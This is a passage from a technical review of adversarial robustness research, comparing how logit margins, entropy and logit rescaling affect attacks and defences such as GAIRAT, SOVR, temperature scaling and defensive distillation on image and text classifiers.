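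The reversal doesn't occur in every case. On CIFAR-100, GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA are less robust than ordinary training under both PGD and AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, MART is about as robust as ordinary training on CIFAR-100 and slightly more robust on SVHN.

On CIFAR-10, PGD with the cross-entropy loss overestimated GAIRAT's robustness by at least 24 points. Switching to the Carlini-Wagner loss, with 100 steps in both PGD columns, accounts for 22 of those points and for 13 of the 15 points that MAIL loses. For these two methods, a gradient attack with a better loss could find most of the adversarial examples that PGD with cross-entropy missed.

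The change of loss lowers MMA's accuracy by less than a percentage point, so it does not explain why MMA is weak against AutoAttack. On the network that Ding and colleagues trained, the drop in accuracy came from targeting each wrong class in turn. Kanai and colleagues suggest that MMA is weak because its gradients are large, but they do not test this.

The SPSA column supports the view that PGD overestimates the robustness of GAIRAT and MAIL. SPSA only estimates gradients, so it should be a weaker attack than PGD, which computes them. It is weaker against ordinary adversarial training, but against GAIRAT it lowers accuracy to 47.4%, while PGD lowers it only to 62.0%. Kanai and colleagues conclude in their appendix that importance-aware methods gain robustness by obscuring gradients, although their main explanation is about logit margins.

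### Histograms of logit margins

To see how the methods affect individual images, Kanai and colleagues attacked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with PGD at the end of training and plotted a histogram of the logit margins. Ordinary adversarial training produced two peaks, one at large margins and one near zero. The researchers interpret the images with large margins as easy and those near zero as hard and close to the decision boundary.

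The importance-aware methods produced margins with a single, sharper peak near zero. Giving hard images more weight did not raise their margins, and giving easy images less weight let their large margins shrink. Kanai and colleagues conclude that this makes the networks easier to attack around the easy images, which ordinary adversarial training would have protected.

Most importance-aware methods also had a higher share of potentially misclassified images than ordinary training, in line with their lower accuracy under AutoAttack. But this share depends on the logit gradients as well as the margins. The largest gradients were longer in the importance-aware networks, which would raise the share even if the margins stayed the same.

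The two-peak pattern depends on the dataset and the stage of training. On SVHN, ordinary adversarial training had two peaks after 100 passes through the data but only one after 200. A single peak is therefore not in itself a sign of failure. GAIRAT and MAIL stand out on CIFAR-10 because their peak is so close to zero.

### The one-vs-the-rest loss

Kanai and colleagues wanted to raise the margins of hard images without lowering those of easy ones. The logit margin loss was an obvious candidate, but it involves only two logits, and the strongest rival before an attack may not be the class whose logit can rise fastest. They chose the one-vs-the-rest (OVR) loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision:

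$$L_{\mathrm{OVR}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-z_y}\right) + \sum_{k \neq y} \log\left(1 + e^{z_k}\right)$$

The OVR loss is low only when the true logit is well above zero and every other logit is well below it. For the logits 5, 3 and 1, with the first class true, the OVR loss is 4.37 and the cross-entropy is 0.14. Subtracting 4 from every logit lowers the OVR loss to 0.68 but doesn't change the margin or the cross-entropy. The OVR loss is never smaller than the cross-entropy, and Kanai and colleagues found that it was about four times as large with ten classes and randomly drawn logits.

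In a simplified problem, the OVR loss provably produces margins that are eventually twice as large as those from cross-entropy. The problem has no network and only one image, whose loss has weight $w$. The $K$ logits start at zero and move freely in the direction that lowers the loss.

Under the OVR loss, the true logit rises and every wrong logit falls by the same amount, so each wrong logit is the negative of the true one and the margin $m$ is twice the true logit. The true logit rises at a rate of $w/(1 + e^{m/2})$. Under cross-entropy, the rate depends on the total probability of the wrong classes, which is about $(K-1)e^{-m}$ for a large margin. The margins then grow at rates of roughly

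$$\frac{dm}{dt} \approx 2w\,e^{-m/2} \ \text{(OVR)}, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} \approx Kw\,e^{-m} \ \text{(cross-entropy)}$$

Solving these equations gives $m \approx 2\log(wt)$ for the OVR loss and $m \approx \log(Kwt)$ for cross-entropy. The ratio of the OVR margin to the cross-entropy margin approaches 2 as $t$ grows, regardless of the weights and the number of classes. The OVR margin grows larger because its growth rate decays as $e^{-m/2}$ rather than $e^{-m}$.

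The same formulas show why reweighting cross-entropy has so little effect. Multiplying an image's weight by ten has the same effect as training on it for ten times as long, and in the long run it adds only $\log 10$, or about 2.3, to the margin.

The ratio approaches 2 slowly as $t$ grows. With ten classes and a weight of 1, the exact solutions give margins of 9.1 and 6.8 at $t = 100$, a ratio of 1.3, and the ratio is only 1.7 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. In adversarial training of real networks, Kanai and colleagues measured ratios from 1.56 on CIFAR-100 to 1.87 on CIFAR-10. The exact solutions match these measurements well, given that they come from a problem with a single image and no network.

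The theorem doesn't involve the input, so it can't show that the decision boundary moves. The larger margins could come from scaling up the logits. Kanai and colleagues have some evidence against this, since scaling would also have lengthened the logit gradients, and in networks trained with their method the gradients were about as long as in ordinary adversarial training.

Their method, switching one-vs-the-rest (SOVR), uses both losses. It attacks each image in a training batch with PGD and ranks the images by their margins after the attack. The fraction $M$ of images with the smallest margins gets the OVR loss, multiplied by $\lambda$, and the rest get cross-entropy. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $M$ was 40% and $\lambda$ was 0.4.

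SOVR shows the opposite pattern to GAIRAT. Its robust accuracy is lower than that of ordinary adversarial training under PGD (50.9% against 52.5%) but higher under AutoAttack (49.4% against 48.0%). The AutoAttack advantage was statistically significant, and adding SOVR to other techniques produced similar gains. With a larger network and a million synthetic training images, for example, it raised robust accuracy from 59.3% to 60.9%.

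Tuning could explain part of an advantage this small. Kanai and colleagues tuned $M$ and $\lambda$ for SOVR but kept the published settings for GAIRAT and MAIL. They also used each network's accuracy on test images under PGD to decide when to stop training it. For GAIRAT, this rule could select a point in training when PGD fails rather than the point when the network is most robust.

### Where the explanation fits

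GAIRAT has the highest accuracy under PGD of any method in the comparison despite its small margins, so a small margin is not enough to make an image easy to flip. Kanai and colleagues report in their appendix that the cross-entropy gradient was smallest for GAIRAT and second smallest for MAIL, and they give this as the reason both methods resist PGD.

A short gradient can't be the whole reason, because PGD uses only the signs of its entries, but it is a clue to what goes wrong. GAIRAT's average margin after the attack was 0.26, compared with 3.66 for ordinary training. If all nine wrong logits were equal, the wrong classes would have a total weight of 0.87 in GAIRAT's cross-entropy gradient and 0.19 in ordinary training's, so GAIRAT's gradient should be longer. It is shorter, even though its largest logit gradients are longer. This suggests that either the gradients of the wrong logits point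 in different directions and partly cancel, or the true and wrong logits tend to move together.

Cancellation would misdirect PGD, as in the earlier example where eight weak rivals outweighed the strongest rival. Maximizing cross-entropy can also end at an input that is still classified correctly, with all ten logits nearly equal. Using the Carlini-Wagner loss avoids both problems, and attacking GAIRAT with it cuts accuracy by 22 points.

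On this reading, small margins explain why PGD overestimates the robustness of GAIRAT and MAIL, but not why AutoAttack finds more adversarial examples for these networks than for networks trained with ordinary adversarial training. The training weights are a likelier cause. If an easy image counts for about 2% as much as a hard one, training does little to keep the decision boundary away from the easy one. Low weights could therefore reduce both margins and robustness without either causing the other.

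The margin explanation is partly supported by comparing methods' average logit margins on attacked training images with their accuracy under AutoAttack on test images. EWAT, a related method, gives extra weight to images with uncertain predictions.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, margin | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | SVHN, margin | SVHN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOVR | 4.34 | 49.4% | 7.59 | 48.5% |
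| Ordinary adversarial training | 3.66 | 48.0% | 7.55 | 45.6% |
| MART | 3.46 | 46.9% | 8.08 | 46.9% |
| EWAT | 2.25 | 48.2% | 9.32 | 47.6% |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 37.7% | 3.91 | 37.6% |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 39.6% | 1.17 | 41.2% |
| MMA | −0.56 | 37.2% | 4.31 | 41.0% |

On both datasets, the three methods with the smallest average margins are also the three least robust. The same is true on CIFAR-100 and for a larger network on CIFAR-10. Very small average margins therefore seem to indicate poor robustness.

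Smaller differences in margin are poor predictors of robustness. EWAT's average margin on CIFAR-10 is almost 40% below that of ordinary training, yet their robust accuracies differ by no more than the variation between runs. On SVHN, SOVR and ordinary training have nearly identical average margins, but SOVR's robust accuracy is almost three points higher. MAIL has smaller margins than GAIRAT on both datasets but is more robust on both.

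Kanai and colleagues caution that a few images with very large margins heavily influence these averages. They measured the margins at the end of training, but the robust accuracies come from the stage when each network did best under PGD.

The clearest evidence against using training margins as a measure of robustness comes from the SOVR paper's own experiments. Applying the OVR loss to a larger share of the images kept increasing the margins on the training set, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only until the share reached 40% and then fell. Margins also grew steadily as $\lambda$ increased, while robust accuracy did not.

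They attribute the decline to overfitting. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images widened as the OVR loss covered more of the data. This explanation is reasonable but leaves open whether margins on test images would follow robustness more closely. The histograms that supported their original explanation also came from training images, so the same reservation applies to that explanation.

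TRADES would be a useful further test because it doesn't give hard images extra weight, yet under AutoAttack it was more robust than ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, though slightly less robust on CIFAR-100. For the larger network on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 52.9%, compared with 51.9% for ordinary adversarial training and 53.1% for SOVR. The histogram for TRADES in Kanai and colleagues' appendix has two peaks close together, which shows that a network can be robust without a wide separation between easy and hard images. Their table of average margins leaves out TRADES, so the results don't establish that it has smaller margins.

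TRADES also kept more of its robustness at perturbation budgets larger than the one used in training. At 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.6% for TRADES, 15.3% for ordinary training, and 16.1% for SOVR, the loss that Kanai and colleagues designed to enlarge margins.

### Entropy as a rival explanation

Kim and colleagues, who introduced EWAT (entropy-weighted adversarial training) in 2021, had already proposed a different cause for the weakness of GAIRAT and MART. They pointed to the high entropy of the networks' predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability across the classes:

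$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely (2.30 for ten classes). To weight each image, EWAT divides the entropy on the attacked image by the batch average and adds 1. An image with average entropy therefore has a weight of 2, and no image has a weight below 1.

Kanai and colleagues reply that logit margins are more directly connected to robustness than entropy is, because the condition that guarantees a prediction includes the margin but not entropy. They add that EWAT still uses weighted cross-entropy, which, by their theorem, enlarges margins slowly. In their tests, SOVR was more robust than EWAT under AutoAttack on all three datasets.

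That result shows that SOVR is the better training method. It doesn't show that margins, and not entropy, caused the earlier failures. The two quantities are related but can differ a good deal. Suppose two correctly classified images both have a logit margin of 0.1 after an attack:

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the true class | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Other logits | nine at 0 | one at 0, eight at −10 |
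| Logit margin | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Entropy | 2.30 | 0.69 |

On the first image, the weight in the cross-entropy gradient is spread over nine rival classes, and their contributions may cancel. On the second, nearly all the weight falls on a single rival, so PGD takes almost the same steps as it would with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Entropy may be a better predictor than the margin of when PGD with cross-entropy will fail, because only entropy distinguishes these cases.

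EWAT's results fit neither explanation well. The method gives more weight to uncertain predictions and, on CIFAR-10, produces smaller margins than ordinary training without losing robustness. Unlike GAIRAT and MAIL, EWAT never reduces an easy image's weight to almost zero, which is consistent with the idea that neglecting easy images reduces robustness. To separate the possible causes, researchers would need to vary the weight on easy images while holding margins and entropy fixed, or change entropy without changing the margins.

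### Margin-based training in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods still try to enlarge margins or use them to choose training images. The experience with GAIRAT shows that their results can't be judged without knowing which attack was used.

In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) compare two methods that aim to enlarge input margins: DyART and a simpler loss by Elsayed and colleagues. The simpler loss estimates each image's distance from the boundary with the first-order formula and penalises distances below a target. Brooks and colleagues add parts of DyART to this loss one at a time, including an initial period of normal training and an exponential penalty on small distances. They use a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and test with both PGD and AutoAttack. They leave out the ten million synthetic images and the weight averaging that accompanied DyART, since either could hide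 the effect of the loss.

The simpler loss estimates the distance as the logit gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient. Differentiating that length would take too much computation, so training treats it as a constant, and each update pushes only to widen the gap. A network can widen the gap by enlarging all its logits, but then the gradient grows too and the estimated distance doesn't change. DyART uses the gradient of the distance itself, so its updates don't push the network to enlarge its logits in this way.

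Other recent work enlarges logit margins without testing against attacks. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) adds the penalty $\max(0, 1 - m)^2$ to cross-entropy, together with a penalty for predictions that change under mild noise or blur. On CIFAR-100 test images, the average logit margin rose from 2.31 to 3.64 (58%), while the overall size of the logits rose by only about 6%, so larger logits don't explain most of the increase. Khazem reports the same two average margins for a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt-Tiny, which are very different networks, so one pair may be an error.

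The robustness tests in that work used 19 common image corruptions, such as noise and blur, and Khazem states that adversarial robustness was not the goal. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.9% to 43.5%. Accuracy on clean images rose by almost the same amount, from 87.6% to 91.1%, so the network may just have become a better classifier overall. The logits also changed 28% less under random noise, but an attacker looks for the worst direction, and random noise is unlikely to point that way.

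*FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on predictions that are correct but have small margins after a perturbation. The method records how much probability each true class loses to each wrong one, giving the most weight to images near or beyond the decision boundary. It then penalises recurring patterns, such as several classes losing probability to the same wrong class. Because raw margins are not comparable across models, the method defines a small margin by a percentile, such as the lowest 10% or 25% of margins on a separate set of perturbed examples.

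Li and colleagues apply this to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and to language models answering multiple-choice questions. They report higher accuracy on the worst-performing class in most settings. They attacked images with PGD and altered text with typing errors, distracting additions and format changes. They did not search for the most damaging text changes, and an attack stronger than PGD might reduce the gains on images.

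Logit margins can also determine which images receive adversarial training at all. Attacking every training image is slow, so Ye and colleagues proposed in 2025 to rank images by their logit margins and attack only some of them. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* compares this approach with random selection and with a new method, AGAT. AGAT alters each image by flipping, cropping or erasing parts of it, then attacks the images whose logits changed most relative to the change in the pixels. These are the robust accuracies under a 50-step PGD attack when training attacked 20% of each batch:

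| Images attacked in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.09% | 14.21% | 8.81% |
| 20%, at random | 31.95% | 10.22% | 8.79% |
| 20%, by logit margin | 31.92% | 12.83% | 5.85% |
| 20%, by AGAT | 38.49% | 18.27% | 12.90% |

Selection by margin was no better than random selection on CIFAR-10 and worse on TinyImageNet, though it helped on CIFAR-100. Training on CIFAR-10 also took longer with margin-based selection, about 100 minutes compared with 19 when PGD attacked every image and 16 with AGAT.

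The theoretical case for AGAT is that a large margin at an image doesn't limit how steeply the logits change nearby. The proof uses a linear classifier whose margin $A$ and slope $n$ can both be arbitrarily large. The boundary is then at a distance of $A/n$, so a steep slope is dangerous only if it is large relative to the margin. The score also ignores the margin. A flipped or cropped image usually differs from the original by far more than 8/255 per pixel value, so the logits' response to it may not indicate how they respond to a small adversarial change.

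The accuracies also need to be treated with caution. Ordinary adversarial training reaches only 36% on CIFAR-10 in this comparison, while Kanai and colleagues obtained 52.5% with a ResNet-18 under a 100-step PGD attack, which suggests that none of its networks trained for long. AGAT's advantage over full adversarial training was measured with PGD and not tested with AutoAttack. In Kanai and colleagues' experiments, a PGD advantage four times as large became a ten-point deficit under AutoAttack.

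## Experiments that rescale the logits of a fixed model

Rescaling the logits of a trained network changes every margin but none of the adversarial examples, so any change in an attack's success rate comes from the attack's search. Comparing networks from two training methods can't isolate the effect of their margins, because the networks also differ in many other ways.

### How to read a change in robust accuracy

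If robust accuracy falls after rescaling, the attack has found adversarial examples that also fool the original network, whereas a rise means only that the attack has become less effective at finding them. The lowest robust accuracy across all the scales tried is therefore the best estimate of robustness. Counting an image as robust only if it survives the attack at every scale may give an even lower figure.

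Attacks that don't depend on the scale of the logits can serve as a control. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, proves that multiplying the logits by a positive constant doesn't change FAB's output. PGD on cross-entropy has no such guarantee. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022), rescaling a network's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 markedly changed its accuracy under PGD.

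Logit scale is only one reason PGD fails. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) looked for irregular logits and gradients in 19 networks and found them in four. On each of the four, PGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy more than seven percentage points higher than stronger attacks did. Only one of the four had logits large enough to cause rounding problems.

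### Multiplying GAIRAT's logits by ten

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), Hitaj, Masi and colleagues applied this test to GAIRAT, the method that gives more weight to training images on which PGD quickly fools the network. Their logit-scaling attack is ordinary PGD, except that it multiplies the logits by a number $\alpha$ before the softmax. They use $\alpha$ only to construct the adversarial examples, which they then test on the unmodified network.

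The experiment compared GAIRAT with ordinary adversarial training and with friendly adversarial training (FAT), which trains on milder adversarial examples. All three networks were wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data. The perturbation budget was 0.031, about 8/255. PGD+ is a stronger version of PGD that takes 40 steps from each of five random starting points.

| Training method | 20-step PGD, published | 20-step PGD, $\alpha = 10$, new | PGD+, published | PGD+, $\alpha = 10$, new |
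|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| FAT | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

The "published" figures come from the papers that introduced or evaluated each method, and Hitaj and colleagues measured only the figures for $\alpha = 10$. They retrained GAIRAT, so a difference between the two copies of the network could account for some of the ten-point drop. Their other experiment, which varied $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100, avoids most of this problem. The attack was strongest at $\alpha = 10$ on GAIRAT but at $\alpha = 1$ on the other two networks.

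Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to a larger $\alpha$ restoring vanished gradients, and they cite an experiment by Croce and Hein as confirmation. But Croce and Hein divided the logits by $\alpha$, so their experiment shows that smaller logits restore vanished gradients, whereas GAIRAT's drop required larger logits.

A better explanation is that PGD had been averaging over too many wrong classes. In the earlier example, where one wrong class has a logit 0.2 higher than eight others, that class gets 13% of the weight that the gradient gives to wrong classes. Multiplying the logits by ten raises its share to 48%. PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss puts all the weight on the wrong class with the highest logit. In experiments by Kanai and colleagues, this attack left a similar GAIRAT network with 44.4% accuracy, close to the 43.89% in the table.

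Multiplying the logits by the same factor of ten can weaken the attack on a network trained with ordinary adversarial training, because its margins are already large. In Kanai and colleagues' wide networks, the average margin on attacked training images was 7.0 for ordinary adversarial training and 0.7 for GAIRAT. Multiplying by ten raises these to 70 and 7. Rounding errors distort the gradient at margins above about 19.5, so they would affect only the first network.

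Hitaj and colleagues report that 200 steps of PGD with a very small step size barely reduced GAIRAT's robust accuracy. Evaluators often add steps to check whether an attack has converged, but here the extra steps follow the same misleading gradient, so they would not have exposed the problem.

Logit scaling is not a substitute for stronger attacks either. Kanai and colleagues repeated the attack with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. The accuracy of GAIRAT and MAIL tended to fall as $\alpha$ rose. On the ResNet-18, their own method, SOVR, had the lowest accuracy under this attack, although its accuracy under AutoAttack is about ten points higher than that of GAIRAT and MAIL.

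### Lowering the temperature of a text classifier

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the logits of text classifiers by changing the softmax temperature. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 enlarges them and makes the classifier more confident. Their main example is DeBERTa, a language model they trained to label film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset as positive or negative.

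Lowering the temperature raised the classifier's average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98% and left its accuracy on unaltered reviews at 88.96%. They then ran four standard attacks. DeepWordBug changes characters and the others replace words. These are the accuracies under attack:

| Attack | Original temperature | Low temperature | Low temperature, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
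| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

For the last column, the attacker finds the temperature that minimizes average cross-entropy on a set of labelled reviews. The attacker then runs the attack on the recalibrated classifier and submits the altered reviews to the original low-temperature one. Recalibration requires access to the logits, because the margin can't be recovered from a probability that has rounded to 1. It removed nearly all of the apparent robustness.

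TextFooler and PWWS rank the words in a review by their influence on the classifier's output. Raina and colleagues compared these rankings before and after the temperature change and found average Spearman correlations of only 0.29 and 0.28. They attribute the low correlations to noise in the probabilities.

Rounding probably causes that noise. With two classes, the probability of the true class always rises with the margin, so in exact arithmetic, changing the temperature would not change which words lower that probability most when removed. But at a very low temperature, the probability can round to exactly 1 whichever word the attack removes. All the words then have zero influence, so their ranking is arbitrary. PGD's trouble with GAIRAT probably comes from averaging over wrong classes, which can't occur here because there is only one wrong class.

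The size of the effect varied by dataset. On AG News, a set of news articles in four classes, lowering the temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 84.79%. On a set of tweets labelled with six emotions, accuracy rose only from 5.77% to 16.62%.

A very high temperature also interfered with the attacks, though less. It raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 20.11% to 32.18%. Recalibration hardly helped the attack because it had failed, leaving the classifier's average confidence at 50.00004%. Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature at which an attack on validation reviews succeeded most often. With that temperature, accuracy under DeepWordBug fell to 21.98%.

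### Overconfidence from gradient normalisation

Developers can produce the same effect by accident. Raina and colleagues noticed this while testing Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), an adversarial training method that had shown promise on images. At each training update, DDi normalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights by dividing it by its length.

Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the normalisation step by removing it, which lowered DDi's average confidence on unaltered reviews from 99.97% to 96.98%, about the same as for ordinary training. They don't explain why normalisation has this effect, but a likely reason is that it gives every batch the same influence on training. A batch that the network already classifies confidently has a tiny gradient, so it would normally have little influence. With normalisation, training keeps pushing that batch's logits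 apart.

Adding normalisation to other training methods had the same result. "PGD training" in this table is adversarial training on the numerical representations of words:

| Training method | Average confidence | Accuracy under TextFooler | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.08% | 17.82% | 17.80% |
| Ordinary, normalised | 99.96% | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| PGD training | 97.56% | 19.92% | 19.90% |
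| PGD training, normalised | 99.96% | 58.02% | 17.73% |
| DDi | 99.97% | 56.54% | 18.36% |

Some robustness survives recalibration. Under PWWS, the normalised PGD network had an accuracy of 25.20%, compared with 20.42% for ordinary training. Its accuracy before recalibration was 64.45%, so about five points of its 44-point advantage remained.

Unrecalibrated results can also lead developers to choose the wrong settings. Raina and colleagues trained DDi using different numbers of steps to search for adversarial examples. With three steps, accuracy under PWWS was 61.07% before recalibration and 23.08% after. With seven steps, it was 40.06% before and 31.21% after. The seven-step model therefore looked less robust before recalibration but was more robust after it.

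Evaluators sometimes look for masked gradients by attacking one network with adversarial examples made for another. That check would have revealed little here, because DDi's accuracy on TextFooler examples made for the ordinary classifier was 52.47%, only four points below its accuracy when attacked directly.

### Training at a high temperature

If a developer divides the logits by 100 during training and removes the division afterwards, the finished network outputs logits 100 times as large as those used to compute its training loss. Defensive distillation enlarged logits in a similar way.

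Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained image classifiers at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 without adversarial training. They tested every network at a temperature of 1. These are some of their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Training temperature | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack |
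|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

Between temperatures of 10 and 30, accuracy under PGD rises by 90 points, while accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack rises by less than four. This jump is much more likely to come from PGD failing than from the decision boundary moving. Xuan and colleagues also found that PGD barely changed the logits of networks trained at high temperatures.

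Even the 37.32% is probably too high, because this version of the Carlini-Wagner attack missed many adversarial examples. It left the network trained at a temperature of 1 with 19.19% accuracy, while PGD reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

Xuan and colleagues argue that testing at a temperature of 1 keeps the attack's gradients from weakening. But for a network trained at a temperature of 100, testing at 1 makes the logits large. Dividing the logits by 100 during the attack would show how much of the robustness is real, but they don't report that test. They concede that these networks are not robust to targeted attacks, which don't have to average over all the wrong classes.

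Raina and colleagues ran the missing check on text by training the film-review classifier at a temperature of 200, with gradient normalisation, and recalibrating it before each attack. Its accuracy was 26.83% under TextFooler and 35.18% under DeepWordBug, compared with 18.79% and 21.11% for a network trained at a temperature of 1. Training at a high temperature therefore seems to give some robustness that rescaling the logits doesn't remove. The benefit was much smaller on the emotion dataset, at less than one percentage point under TextFooler.

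The proposed explanation is that high-temperature training pushes the logits apart, which makes it harder for an attacker to change the predicted class. Larger logits alone can't explain this; training would have to enlarge the margins relative to how fast the logits change with the input.

### Rescaling in recent defences and robustness scores

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes a defence against attacks that use only the network's scores, such as Square Attack. The defence multiplies the logits by a new random number for each query. For example, one of Square Attack's random changes might reduce the margin from 2 to 1.5. If the random factors for the two queries are 0.5 and 5, the attacker sees the margin rise from 1 to 7.5 and discards a useful change.

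Rescaling the logits of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by factors between 0.5 and 1,000 reduced Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 43.05% at a perturbation budget of 0.05. The rescaling didn't change the network's accuracy or which inputs were adversarial examples. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that this defence doesn't work against attacks that use only the predicted label.

They also tested an attacker who averages the scores from ten queries at each step. In that test, which used more images and a limit of 1,000 steps, averaging raised the success rate from 36.34% to 42.53%. A simpler way around the defence is to use the DLR loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits and so isn't affected by the random factor. This loss could also be computed from probabilities, as long as they haven't rounded to zero, because the differences between their logarithms equal the differences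 between the logits.

Logit scale also affects scores that researchers use to rank networks by robustness. The earlier GREAT Score depends on the softmax temperature, and its developers chose the temperature that made its ranking agree best with the Carlini-Wagner attack. *GF-Score* (2026) avoids running attacks by choosing the temperature at which the scores correlate best with accuracy on unaltered images. This approach relies on the assumption that more robust networks within the same family of defences also tend to be more accurate. The assumption is risky across training methods. In Kanai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, MMA had the highest accuracy on unaltered images (85.5%) but the lowest under AutoAttack (37.2%).

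### Two explanations for GAIRAT's results

GAIRAT's small margins could mean that its images are close to the decision boundary. Alternatively, they could weaken PGD, causing it to miss existing adversarial examples.

The logit-scaling attack is direct evidence that PGD was missing adversarial examples. Multiplying GAIRAT's logits by ten can't create new adversarial examples, because it doesn't change the model's predictions, but it raised the share of test images on which PGD fooled the model by about ten percentage points. Since only the scale changed, the small scale of the original logits must have been part of the reason PGD missed those examples.

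Multiplying the logits increases the margins but also lowers the entropy of the predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether small margins or high entropy made PGD fail.

Rescaling experiments rule out the simplest version of the claim that small margins make GAIRAT fragile. Permanently multiplying the logits of Kanai and colleagues' wide GAIRAT network by ten would raise its average margin to about 7, the same as for ordinary adversarial training, but the network would be exactly as easy to fool as before. These experiments can't test whether GAIRAT's margins are small relative to the slopes of its logits, because rescaling leaves that ratio unchanged.

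Results under better attacks still suggest that GAIRAT leaves more images within 8/255 of the boundary than ordinary adversarial training does. When each network was attacked at the logit scale that lowered its accuracy most, 20-step PGD left GAIRAT with 43.89% accuracy and ordinary adversarial training with 46.73%. On Kanai and colleagues' wide networks, AutoAttack left GAIRAT with 41.8% and ordinary adversarial training with 51.9%. These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so a stronger attack could narrow the gap.

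Both explanations can therefore be partly right. On the wide networks, GAIRAT's accuracy was 21 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while ordinary adversarial training lost only three points. This left GAIRAT ten points behind ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack. PGD's failure explains GAIRAT's apparent lead under that attack, and a closer decision boundary would explain why it was less accurate under AutoAttack.

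It is unclear whether the small margins reflect the closer boundary, since GAIRAT's low weights on easy images could have caused both. Researchers could test this by using FAB to measure each image's distance to the boundary in both networks. If small margins reflect closeness to the boundary, the images whose margins shrank most relative to the slopes of their logits should also have moved closest to it.

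## Defences tested again with stronger and adaptive attacks

GAIRAT looked robust under PGD until Hitaj and colleagues rescaled its logits in a simple adaptive attack, one designed for the defence under test. Adaptive attacks, and sometimes just longer runs of ordinary ones, have overturned many other robustness claims. In most of the cases below, the defence changed the size or spacing of the logits, and standard attacks then missed adversarial examples.

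### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which leaves a network with very large logits, was a prominent early case. In the first tests, distillation appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner replied with three new attacks, one for each of three ways of measuring the size of a change to the input. All three succeeded every time, on distilled and ordinary networks alike. Because these attacks look for the smallest change that works, with no fixed limit on its size, the size of the changes is a better measure of robustness than the success rate. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation did not significantly increase robustness.

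The distilled network's large margins made the earlier attacks' gradients round to zero, a problem that a loss based on logits avoids. Since the large margins had caused those attacks to fail, the margins were not further evidence of robustness.

### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Two years later, three researchers at Google Brain proposed defences that make logits more alike or smaller. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, add a penalty to the training loss for pairs of images $x$ and $x'$:

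$$\lambda \, D\big(z(x), z(x')\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how much the two lists of logits differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In adversarial logit pairing, $x'$ is an adversarial version of $x$. In clean logit pairing, $x$ and $x'$ are two unaltered training images picked at random, usually from different classes. Logit squeezing uses no pairs and penalises the size of the logits directly.

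A network can lower the clean pairing penalty just by shrinking its logits. Suppose one image has logits of 5 and 0, and an image of the other class has 0 and 5. The squared distance between the two lists is 50. Dividing every logit by five reduces that distance to 2 and both margins from 5 to 1, but does not move the decision boundary.

Kannan and colleagues had included clean pairing to find out how much of the benefit came from pairing each image with its own adversarial version. To their surprise, clean pairing seemed to make networks robust on MNIST and SVHN. They guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they tried squeezing. Both methods were attractive because neither requires attacking images during training, and adversarial training on ImageNet had taken them about six days on 53 machines.

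Their main claim was that adversarial pairing made ImageNet networks more robust than adversarial training did, for perturbations of up to 16/255. Under the strongest targeted attack tested, the network trained with pairing classified 27.9% of images correctly, compared with 3.9% for one adversarially trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images. None of the attacks ran for more than ten steps.

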